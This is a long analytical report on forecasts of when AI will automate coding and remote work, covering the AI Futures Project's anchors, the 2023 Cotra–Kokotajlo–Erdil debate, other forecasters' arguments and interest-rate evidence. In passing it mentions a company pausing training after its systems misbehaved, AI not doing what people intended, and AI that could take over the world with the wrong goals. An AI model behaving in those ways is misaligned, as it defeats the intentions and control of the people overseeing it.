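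Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because new data led them to shorten their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change was a judgement rather than a measurement, and at four months per doubling it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

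By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with time horizons as its only anchor. In that month's update, it conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other anchors, and each forecaster chose how much weight to give each of the three.

One of the new anchors is the revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The AI Futures forecasters extend this relationship to guess how much revenue a company would have when it builds an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold as the current rate. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on things other than AI ability, such as profit margins and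 how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

The anchor they trust most is the coding speed-up, the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of software engineers at AI companies. A factor of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that the factor minus 1 grows exponentially. The wait is then:

doubling time × log₂((target factor − 1) / (present factor − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for the present factor, 20 for the target and five months for the doubling time. The ratio is (20 − 1)/(2 − 1), or 19, so reaching the target takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input, with time counted from August 2026.

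| Present factor | Target factor | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

The target matters much less here than it does for time horizons, which is the main reason the authors prefer this anchor. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast. The present factor matters more, but the evidence about it is poor. A METR study found factors between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks these are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 had an average of 4, but employees have reasons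 to overestimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer measures how much they get done.

The doubling time is even harder to estimate. In Anthropic's surveys, the factor rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The factor minus 1 therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled every two months. The AI Futures team lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos, the model in the later survey, was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo chose five months out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower. The two surveys also aren't quite comparable. The 1.25 was the median answer in a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean. Some of the apparent growth could come from asking different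 people and summarizing their answers differently.

### How independent the anchors are

All three anchors gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo, who had only guessed the parameters and let the model calculate the results, and it made him slightly more confident. He also noted that slowing *AI 2027* to 75% of its pace gives an Automated Coder in mid-2027, not far from the other dates.

Agreement between methods is good evidence when their errors are independent. These methods share a simulation, so if effective compute grows more slowly than the authors expect, all three dates will be too early. They also depend on some of the same events. For example, one very good new model raises time horizons, speeds up coding and increases revenue all at once. The same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they already had rough dates in mind. The AI Futures Project admits that this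 may have subconsciously biased its choices. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland looked at the simple speed-up model's results before setting his speed-up parameters.

How much this matters depends on how correlated the errors are. Suppose each anchor gives a date with a typical error of two years. If the errors are independent, averaging the three dates reduces the typical error to about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to about 1.9 years, so the second and third anchors add very little. A METR researcher has published another timelines model, but it is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so agreement between those two would be even weaker evidence.

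The three anchors do protect against one mistake. If time horizons turned out to be a useless measure of coding ability, the forecast from the speed-up anchor could still be right.

### From a model's output to a belief

The forecasters all adjust the model's results before settling on a forecast. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the model he preferred gave December 2028. He chose a later date because the model might be flawed or leave something out, and because other approaches to the question pointed to later dates. A few months later, critics found the errors described above. Lifland couldn't have known about the bug, but he was right to expect errors in a new and complicated model.

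He adjusts the models' forecasts in both directions. In January 2026 he put the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the new model did, but he put AGI about 1.5 years earlier, according to the AI Futures Project, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and on the rest of the economy. In August he again adjusted the Automated Coder date later, but by less than in 2025, because the team had tested this model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model allows for.

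Halstead's August forecast shows the size of such an allowance. With his parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. One way to reach the same numbers is to suppose that the model is roughly right with a probability of 80%, and that otherwise the chance is only 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

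0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Halstead didn't describe his reasoning this way, but the calculation shows what the adjustment implies. Anyone who thinks a model of this kind has an even chance of being badly wrong should adjust further. With the same figures and a weight of 50%, the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 falls below half, to 45%.

Halstead also had reasons to expect an earlier date. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, at least on tasks with checkable answers. He also expected more spending on data centres than the model assumed. But he worried that coding might stop speeding up because AI makes poor judgements or doesn't do what people intended, even if its technical ability keeps improving.

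### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The August probabilities are all conditional on nobody slowing AI development down, because the forecasters find such conditional forecasts more informative than guesses about politics. Readers who want to know what will actually happen have to account for politics themselves.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown before 2030, and that a slowdown would reduce the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 20%. Halstead's 60% then becomes:

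0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

A forecast that early arrival is more likely than not can therefore lead to a slightly more than 50% chance of late arrival, even if opinions about the technology don't change.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Pauses of a few weeks make little difference by themselves. If the probability is rising by 15 percentage points a year, even a two-month delay lowers it by only 2.5 points. A pause at one company may not delay the milestone at all, since it arrives when any leading company reaches it. Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

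The pauses matter more as evidence about what companies might do later. They show that a leading company will sometimes stop when its own systems misbehave, which makes a longer slowdown somewhat more likely than it seemed in 2025. But a company gives up much less by stopping for a few weeks to repair safeguards than by letting a competitor get ahead for a year. The voluntary slowdown that Amodei called for would be a better test, and it requires companies and governments to agree.

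### Limits on computing power

Much of the progress so far has come from using more computing power, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending for long. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it reaches $243 billion in five years and almost $20 trillion in nine, which is more than half of American GDP. Spending growth has to slow well before that, and extending a trend from the years of rapid growth will then give dates that are too early.

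A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, describes another limit that may apply sooner. According to the post, time horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because companies will have less room to expand reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. They could expand it very quickly while it took up only a small part of their computing budgets. Raising its share of a fixed budget from 1% to 50% increases it fiftyfold, but after that it can at most double unless the whole budget grows. The post still gives a median of three years to AGI.

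The AI Futures Model already accounts for some of this. One of its authors told a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement that computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly over time in the model. This spreads the later dates over more years. In Halstead's forecast, the probability reaches 60% by January 2030 but rises only 20 points over the next five years. A limit on computing power in the late 2020s is therefore a good reason to expect a long delay if the milestone hasn't arrived by then. It is a weaker reason to think the milestone won't arrive before the limit takes effect, unless the threshold is as high as Lifland's 125 years and growth doesn't speed up.

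### Benchmarks and real research

Naam's data from OpenAI and Google suggest that the trend measures the wrong thing. On real tasks inside these companies, Naam finds an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some gap was to be expected, since METR compares AI with people new to the task, and an expert in the codebase might be up to ten times as fast.

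A constant gap would only delay the milestone. Making up a factor of 33 takes five doublings, or 1.2 years at the faster pace and 2.9 at the slower one. A growing gap is more serious, and Naam argues that this one grew between June and October 2026. Ability on real work may have grown faster than the success rate suggests, because researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold the rate down. Five months is also a short time to measure a trend.

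The AI Futures Model has always acknowledged that benchmarks are easier than real work. Lifland set his 2025 threshold at ten years partly for this reason, and the speed-up anchor doesn't use benchmarks. These choices fairly answer the charge that the model ignored the gap. But if the surveys behind the speed-up anchor are too optimistic, the model has no good measure of real work.

METR's November results support part of Naam's case. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI ability, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, but they have no quick way to check whether a new research direction is good. The finding about Opus 5's research taste is evidence against Naam's case, but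 it comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it's still doubtful whether AI can choose good research directions. That doubt matters more for AI that replaces researchers than for an Automated Coder, which can leave the choice of direction to people.

### Whether AI research compounds

The early dates for AGI also depend on AI speeding up AI research, as it does in *AI 2027*. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR, however, had attributed most of it to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because parts of METR's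 report are redacted.

Even if METR is right, the effect may not grow much further. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. They may have been exaggerating. But both figures could also be roughly right if half of the time it takes to make progress goes into things that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run. A twelvefold speed-up of the other half then gives:

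1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.8

Under this assumption, even infinitely fast staff would only double the pace. An Automated Coder could then arrive on schedule without causing the explosion that *AI 2027* describes.

Tom Davidson, who made the base-rate calculation, considers this question in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He concluded from METR's report that the first stage was much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate improvement in AI had greatly increased useful labour. He changed his mind less about the second stage. He thinks a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. Some algorithms may also show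 their value only in larger training runs, which more labour can't replace. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, which Davidson counts as some evidence against later bottlenecks.

He concluded that METR's findings were strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The AI Futures Project had moved in a similar direction in August, when it began accounting for the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely in its forecasts. Doubts about continued acceleration therefore have little effect on forecasts for the Automated Coder, but they are a good reason to give later dates for AGI and even later dates for a transformed economy.

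Halstead's August forecast implies about a 64% probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2030 and at least 80% by the end of 2040, if nobody slows development. The 64% is interpolated between the forecast's values of 60% for January 2030 and 80% for January 2035. The 2035 value also serves as the lower bound for 2040.

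## Three forecasters with the same evidence and different dates: Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil

In *AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, 2023), a three-hour written debate, three forecasters accepted much the same trend model but still differed tenfold about how long transformative AI will take. They were Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Oliver Habryka moderated.

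Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs people did fully remotely in 2023, whether or not employers used it. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalled that each forecast was about three times as long as the next shortest.

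All three distributions had an early peak and a long tail, but Erdil's tail was much longer. He gave a one-in-three chance that the milestone would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030 rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that his median was based on intuition and only expressed the odds at which he would bet.

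### What they disagreed about

All three took seriously a model by Tom Davidson in which AGI arrives when developers have enough computing power. In the model, better algorithms reduce the amount they need, and AI helps with the research. Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would think the model had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

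Cotra thought Erdil should trust models based on computing power more, because people who forecast that way, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, had done better than others. As Erdil understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. Erdil didn't find that forecast impressive, because if AI reaches that level in 2037, it will have taken 49 years instead of 22.

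Kokotajlo's estimate of how much computing power transformative AI would need was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, partly because he thought AI could learn to do long projects from a huge amount of training on short tasks and a little on long ones. Cotra pointed out that language models were bad at learning new skills from a few examples and that unusual inputs confused them. She expected developers to get around both problems, but with larger models and more tedious work than Kokotajlo allowed for.

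Their medians make this disagreement look larger than it is. In 2023 AI companies could still increase their computing power quickly by spending more, but within a few years they would need new chip factories. Cotra gave a 25% chance that the milestone would arrive before then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Since both expected slower progress afterwards, moving some probability from one period to the other changes the median by many years. Cotra called the difference between 25% and 50% a single bit of evidence, too little to argue about productively, though it is a factor of three in odds.

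Erdil also thought Kokotajlo had allowed too little time for delays. Kokotajlo replied that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend, since they don't halve the trend's slope to allow for bad planning. He could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025, and had already doubled that wait to get 2027. Cotra observed that uncertainty about almost anything makes "more than four years" more likely, because there is little room for an earlier date.

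Near the end of their discussion, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in six stages. For each stage, all three forecasters estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to that point.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
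| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some new games decently | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and it doubles researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Late 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By late 2025 in this scenario, Kokotajlo's odds have risen by a factor of 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. The three therefore nearly agreed on how strongly these events would count as evidence, and most of their disagreement came from their starting estimates. Erdil's jump to 95% depended on how he interpreted the next stage. If AI did the research but couldn't do the other work of running an AI company, he would raise his estimate only slightly, or not at all.

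### Erdil's case for a median of twenty years

By spring 2025, many people in AI treated timelines of one to ten years as the default. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30% chance that this happens within ten.

Erdil first asked which trend supports a date only a few years away. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and people who extrapolate from their general impression of AI's intelligence don't know how impressive it has to become. He preferred to extrapolate revenue. Jobs that can be done remotely pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and from this he estimated that they pay about $20 trillion worldwide. If chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven to eight years.

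Erdil expected revenue growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but at most twice more after 2000, adjusted for inflation. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If seven doublings remain and the next takes a year, all seven would take seven years at a constant growth rate but 26 years under his forecast, because each doubling would take 1/0.7 times as long as the one before.

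One reply is that revenue can lag far behind AI's abilities. If competition cut the price of AI work to a tenth of human wages, automating all remote work would bring in only $2 trillion, a level revenue would reach more than three doublings sooner. Kokotajlo and Cotra had also agreed in 2023 that AI companies would use AI engineers long before the rest of the economy did.

The slowdown hasn't come yet either. Erdil noted that Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising by about $20 billion a quarter, or $80 billion a year. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue grew 106% in the year to July 2026, which added almost $200 billion to the annualized figure. At that growth rate, Nvidia's annualized revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2032. With Erdil's slowdown, and assuming the next doubling takes a year,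 it would get there in about 2042.

Erdil also argued that software research can't keep speeding itself up for long. A researcher's job involves much more than writing code, and research can run short of data as well as the computing power that Davidson worried about. Erdil saw about a 10% chance that at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled.

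Erdil admitted that these arguments were "not very strong", and thought that if they failed, such a speed-up was about as likely as not. He put the overall chance of the speed-up at 10%. If it is nearly impossible when the arguments hold, he must give them only a 20% chance of failing, which is a lot of trust in weak arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats the question as much more open, because nobody knows what happens when there is far more research talent than computing power. METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, which is some evidence against Erdil, though that increase is far short of tenfold.

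His last argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines. Evolution has had a very long time to improve people's perception and movement, but hardly any to improve their arithmetic. Erdil estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that require many steps. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on the remaining tasks, so AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced.

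This gave him another reason to estimate 20 years. If chips keep improving at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, data centres in the mid-2040s could perform 10²⁶ operations a second, about ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, or about as many as four million brains.

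Four million brains would still be plenty for AI research, which employs far fewer people. So a chip shortage could delay the replacement of all remote workers without stopping AI from automating AI research first. Erdil also granted that companies can train a system once and run many copies, and can use scarce chips to replace the most productive workers. But he pointed out that these advantages already existed in 2025, when AI earned only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, close to the world's economic output per person. Earnings per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT's release, although the models had improved enormously.

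### Whether current systems can have new ideas

Erdil's doubts are about the cost and speed of automation. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written dialogue, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that present methods lead to general intelligence at all. His opponent, Abram Demski, began with a 50–60% chance that AI surpassing people at almost everything would arrive within about five years. Benson-Tilsen gave a chance below 4% that the work of today's AI companies would lead to AGI by 2030.

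He argues that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms, and that there is no strong evidence that anyone has most of them. Language models improved quickly because companies trained them on nearly everything people had written, which they can do only once. He compares the usual extrapolation to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people invented engines.

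Demski replied that companies had already changed their methods twice when progress required it, adding training on human feedback in 2022 and training on problems with checkable answers in 2024. He also doubted that AI needs much creativity to speed up research, because AI that programs well could, under human direction, build and combine the many published ideas that nobody has had time to work on. Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI would help but thought it unlikely to more than double the speed of the research that matters, because the missing ideas come from long struggle and the companies weren't looking for them.

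By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of early arrival to about 30%. He thought it required either one or two more big changes in training, or enough progress from scale alone before funding ran out in about 2028. He gave scale alone less than a 10% chance of being enough, even if training runs grew 568-fold by July 2030, so most of his 30% depended on methods nobody had invented yet.

Demski also worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't do. Benson-Tilsen therefore named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: invent many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science unaided, and match the models of the time with 300 times less training data.

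AI has since come closer to the first of these. Demski had found that models usually made a basic logical error when they tried to prove new theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The manuscripts show that AI can produce new proofs, which is a lesser achievement than inventing concepts that mathematicians adopt. They are hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat what they have read, but Benson-Tilsen hadn't claimed that, since he credited models with a small amount of flexible intelligence.

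### Observations that separate the views

A debate like this helps us compare the probabilities of short and long timelines if each side says in advance what it expects. Erdil described a "median world" in which AI becomes a valuable industry but doesn't transform the economy, and Kokotajlo described his six stages. The table compares some of their expectations with what has happened.

| Observation | Expectation in 2023 | By late 2026 |
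|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Erdil: perhaps by 2028 | Happened in 2025 |
| An AI company earns $30 billion a year | Erdil: about 2033 | Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion |
| AI quickly learns an unfamiliar kind of game | Erdil and Cotra: not within a few years | Partly |
| AI does nearly all the research at an AI company | Kokotajlo's scenario: early 2026 | AI "leads" 26% of the work at Anthropic |
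| Superintelligent AGI | Kokotajlo's scenario: late 2026 | Hasn't happened |

The revenue figure comes from an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and the 26% is Anthropic's own estimate for August. The game row matters most for Erdil, who had said he would move substantially towards shorter timelines if he saw AI learn a new type of video game in about an hour. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar with unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The best score was about 0.5% in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A high score would be weaker evidence if the system had practised on many similar puzzles, because Erdil was impressed by how much the new task differed from the training.

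Events have therefore moved much faster than in Erdil's median world and somewhat slower than in Kokotajlo's scenario. Ryan Greenblatt had already reached a similar conclusion in a January 2025 review of the debate. But like those in the early chapters of *AI 2027*, these events come before AI can replace remote workers, so they don't rule out slow progress in the last stage before it can.

All three have changed their forecasts since 2023. Cotra wrote in early 2025 that her timelines had become substantially shorter and were now close to Greenblatt's, which were halfway between her old forecast of 13 years and Kokotajlo's of 4 (the geometric mean is about 7). She had funded tests using tasks that take experts from 15 minutes to a few hours, and AI was on course to master them in half the two to three years she had expected. By the time of Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*,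 she had moved to METR and thought AI that could sustain itself without people was nearly imminent.

Erdil's median moved from about 2063 to 2045 in a year and a half, though full automation of remote work is a slightly stricter milestone. He has since left Epoch AI and, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. Kokotajlo's median moved the other way, from 2027 to 2028 by April 2025. The gap between their medians shrank from 36 years to 17, mostly because of Erdil's change. Kokotajlo later pushed his forecast out to 2030, then moved it earlier again after METR's report.

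### Averaging the three forecasts

A reader who can't tell which of the three is right can average their probabilities for each date. As an illustration, assume that every year has the same chance of success until the milestone arrives. A forecaster with a median of m years then gives arrival within t years a probability of:

1 − 2^(−t/m)

| Arrival within | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
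| 4 years | 50% | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| 10 years | 82% | 41% | 16% | 47% |
| 20 years | 97% | 66% | 29% | 64% |

The average reaches 50% after about 11.5 years, or in 2035.

The figures for four years are very close to the 50%, 20% and 6% that the three gave for AGI by 2027, so the assumption works well for early dates. It fails for late dates, because it implies that Erdil would put the chance of the milestone taking more than 175 years at 5%, and he said 20%.

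The average also has to change as time passes without the milestone. Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast implied a 59% chance of three years passing without it, and Erdil's implied 95%, so Kokotajlo's weight in the average falls from 33% to 25% and Erdil's rises to 40%. The updated average gives about a 22% chance of the milestone by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2040. The update ignores everything that has happened since 2023 except that the milestone hasn't arrived.

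### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord thinks such an average is a reasonable choice. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that experts' lasting disagreement is itself a reason to spread probability over a wide range of dates. Anyone who gives a narrow range must be nearly sure that equally well-informed people are wrong, although between equals the other person is right about half the time. Many of those people also have evidence from fields that no single forecaster can judge. Most experts are already uncertain, and in a collection of leading estimates from 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

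Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. His milestone is AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Experts' opinions aren't independent, though. Erdil gave half his weight to a model on which he would agree with Cotra, so the equal average gives that model half the total weight, not a third. Cotra now defers heavily to Greenblatt and engineers like him. Demski admitted that his median was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and only years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. If two more people who shared Kokotajlo's view joined the average, the chance within ten years would rise from 47% to 61% without any new evidence, so whether short timelines come out ahead at that cut-off can depend on which forecasters are included.

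Shared assumptions could make everyone wrong in the same direction, so they are also a reason to be more uncertain than the spread of opinions suggests. This objection supports Ord's advice to keep a broad distribution, but it makes the distribution's centre harder to locate.

Some forecasters may also deserve more weight than others. Cotra said in 2023 that Kokotajlo was one of the few people whose recorded views in 2020 had been clearly more accurate than hers on how developers would build transformative AI and how fast it would progress. Giving him double weight raises the ten-year figure to 55%, while giving Erdil double weight instead lowers it to 39%. Kokotajlo's record supports giving him more weight on the pace of AI development, but he conceded in the debate that he had expected companies to pursue AGI more single-mindedly than they did. Nobody has a record of predicting when AI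 replaces remote workers, because it hasn't happened.

Ord's rule about equals also applies best before anyone has heard the arguments. A forecaster who has found a definite mistake in someone's reasoning can stop giving that person an even chance of being right. But in the 2023 debate, nobody found a mistake that the others accepted as decisive.

Ord thinks choosing between short and long timelines is the wrong way to frame the question, but a broad distribution still has a median. His own distribution makes long timelines more probable if the cut-off is 2036 and short ones more probable if it is 2040. Breadth also doesn't determine where the median falls, since an interval from 3 to 100 years is compatible with a median of 2033 or of 2060. Erdil made the related point in 2023 that being more uncertain isn't enough to produce a distribution, because one still has to choose a typical timescale.

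Ord's advice is more useful for planning. He compares a minister who picks a convenient timeline to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. But a funder deciding whether to prepare for early or late arrival still has to estimate the odds.

Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years and a median date of 2038, which implies a probability of about 20% by the end of 2030 and a little over 50% by the end of 2040. Erdil's 2025 forecast gives the full automation of remote work a 30% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045. Interpolating between those points and zero in April 2025 gives about 17% by the end of 2030 and 41% by the end of 2040.

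## What interest rates and forecasting platforms imply

Bond prices reflect the views of everyone who trades, so using them avoids having to choose which forecasters to include in an average. Traders also lose money when they are wrong. In a January 2023 forum post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that this makes long-term interest rates a good test of AI timelines, and that rates were far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), their paper developing the argument, defines transformative AI as AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction.

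### Why people would save less

The argument is about real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and some will want to borrow. People who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save either. Both groups lend less, which raises real rates, so the argument works even if investors disagree about whether AI will be wonderful or fatal.

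Economists summarise the relation as:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying, and θ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consumption that varies from year to year. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is certain to be 2%, the one-year real interest rate is 3%.

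Now suppose there is a 20% chance that growth will be 30% and an 80% chance that it will be 2%. Average growth is 7.6%, which would give a rate of 8.6%. That is slightly too high, because a bond's payment is worth less to people who have become rich. When θ is 1, someone who consumes 1.3 times as much values an extra dollar 1/1.3 times as much. The correct method is to work out what the bond is worth in each case, average the two values, and calculate the rate from the resulting price:

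price of a promise of $1 in a year = (0.8/1.02 + 0.2/1.30) / 1.01 = $0.9289

rate = 1/0.9289 − 1 = 7.7%, or about 8%

The low-growth case counts for more than its 80% probability because people would need the money more in that case. A risk of extinction raises the rate. With 2% growth and a 5% chance of extinction during the year, the rate is 8.4%.

Over longer periods, this weighting makes rates much less sensitive to a moderate chance of transformation. The table applies the same method to two bonds, assuming 2% growth before the transformation and 30% after.

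| Chance of transformation | 10-year rate, if it would begin in 3 years | 30-year rate, if it would begin in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 22.1% | 21.1% |

At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on both 10-year and 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years and were not pricing in a high probability of transformation within 30 to 50 years. A 50% chance of explosive growth within three years is hard to reconcile with a 10-year rate of 1.6%. But a 20% chance would add only about two percentage points to that rate, which had risen by more than 2.6 points since March 2022 while central banks were fighting inflation. Rate changes caused by ordinary economic news can therefore hide a substantial chance of early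 transformation.

### Rates and growth in the past

In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates have tended to precede long periods of high growth. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow and shrink together. Chow and colleagues also compared real rates with professional forecasts of ten-year growth from surveys covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. That suggests a θ of 0.5 instead of 1, in which case 30% growth would still imply a real rate of 16%. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

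There is no comparable historical test for extinction, so the evidence comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, though nobody has observed how a whole economy behaves when investors fear extinction.

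### Bond yields when new models come out

If the theory is right, news of faster AI progress should raise yields, the returns that bonds offer at their current prices. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* using the release dates of major AI models. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 such dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. They measured how yields on US government bonds changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, then repeated this with 30 days on each side. To check whether chance could explain the results, they did the same for 5,000 sets of random dates.

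Yields fell around the 30 releases by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the declines lasted about six weeks. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce a change this large about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases during which Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for AGI earlier, and yields didn't change significantly around the other 13. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Removing two or three dates can make the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

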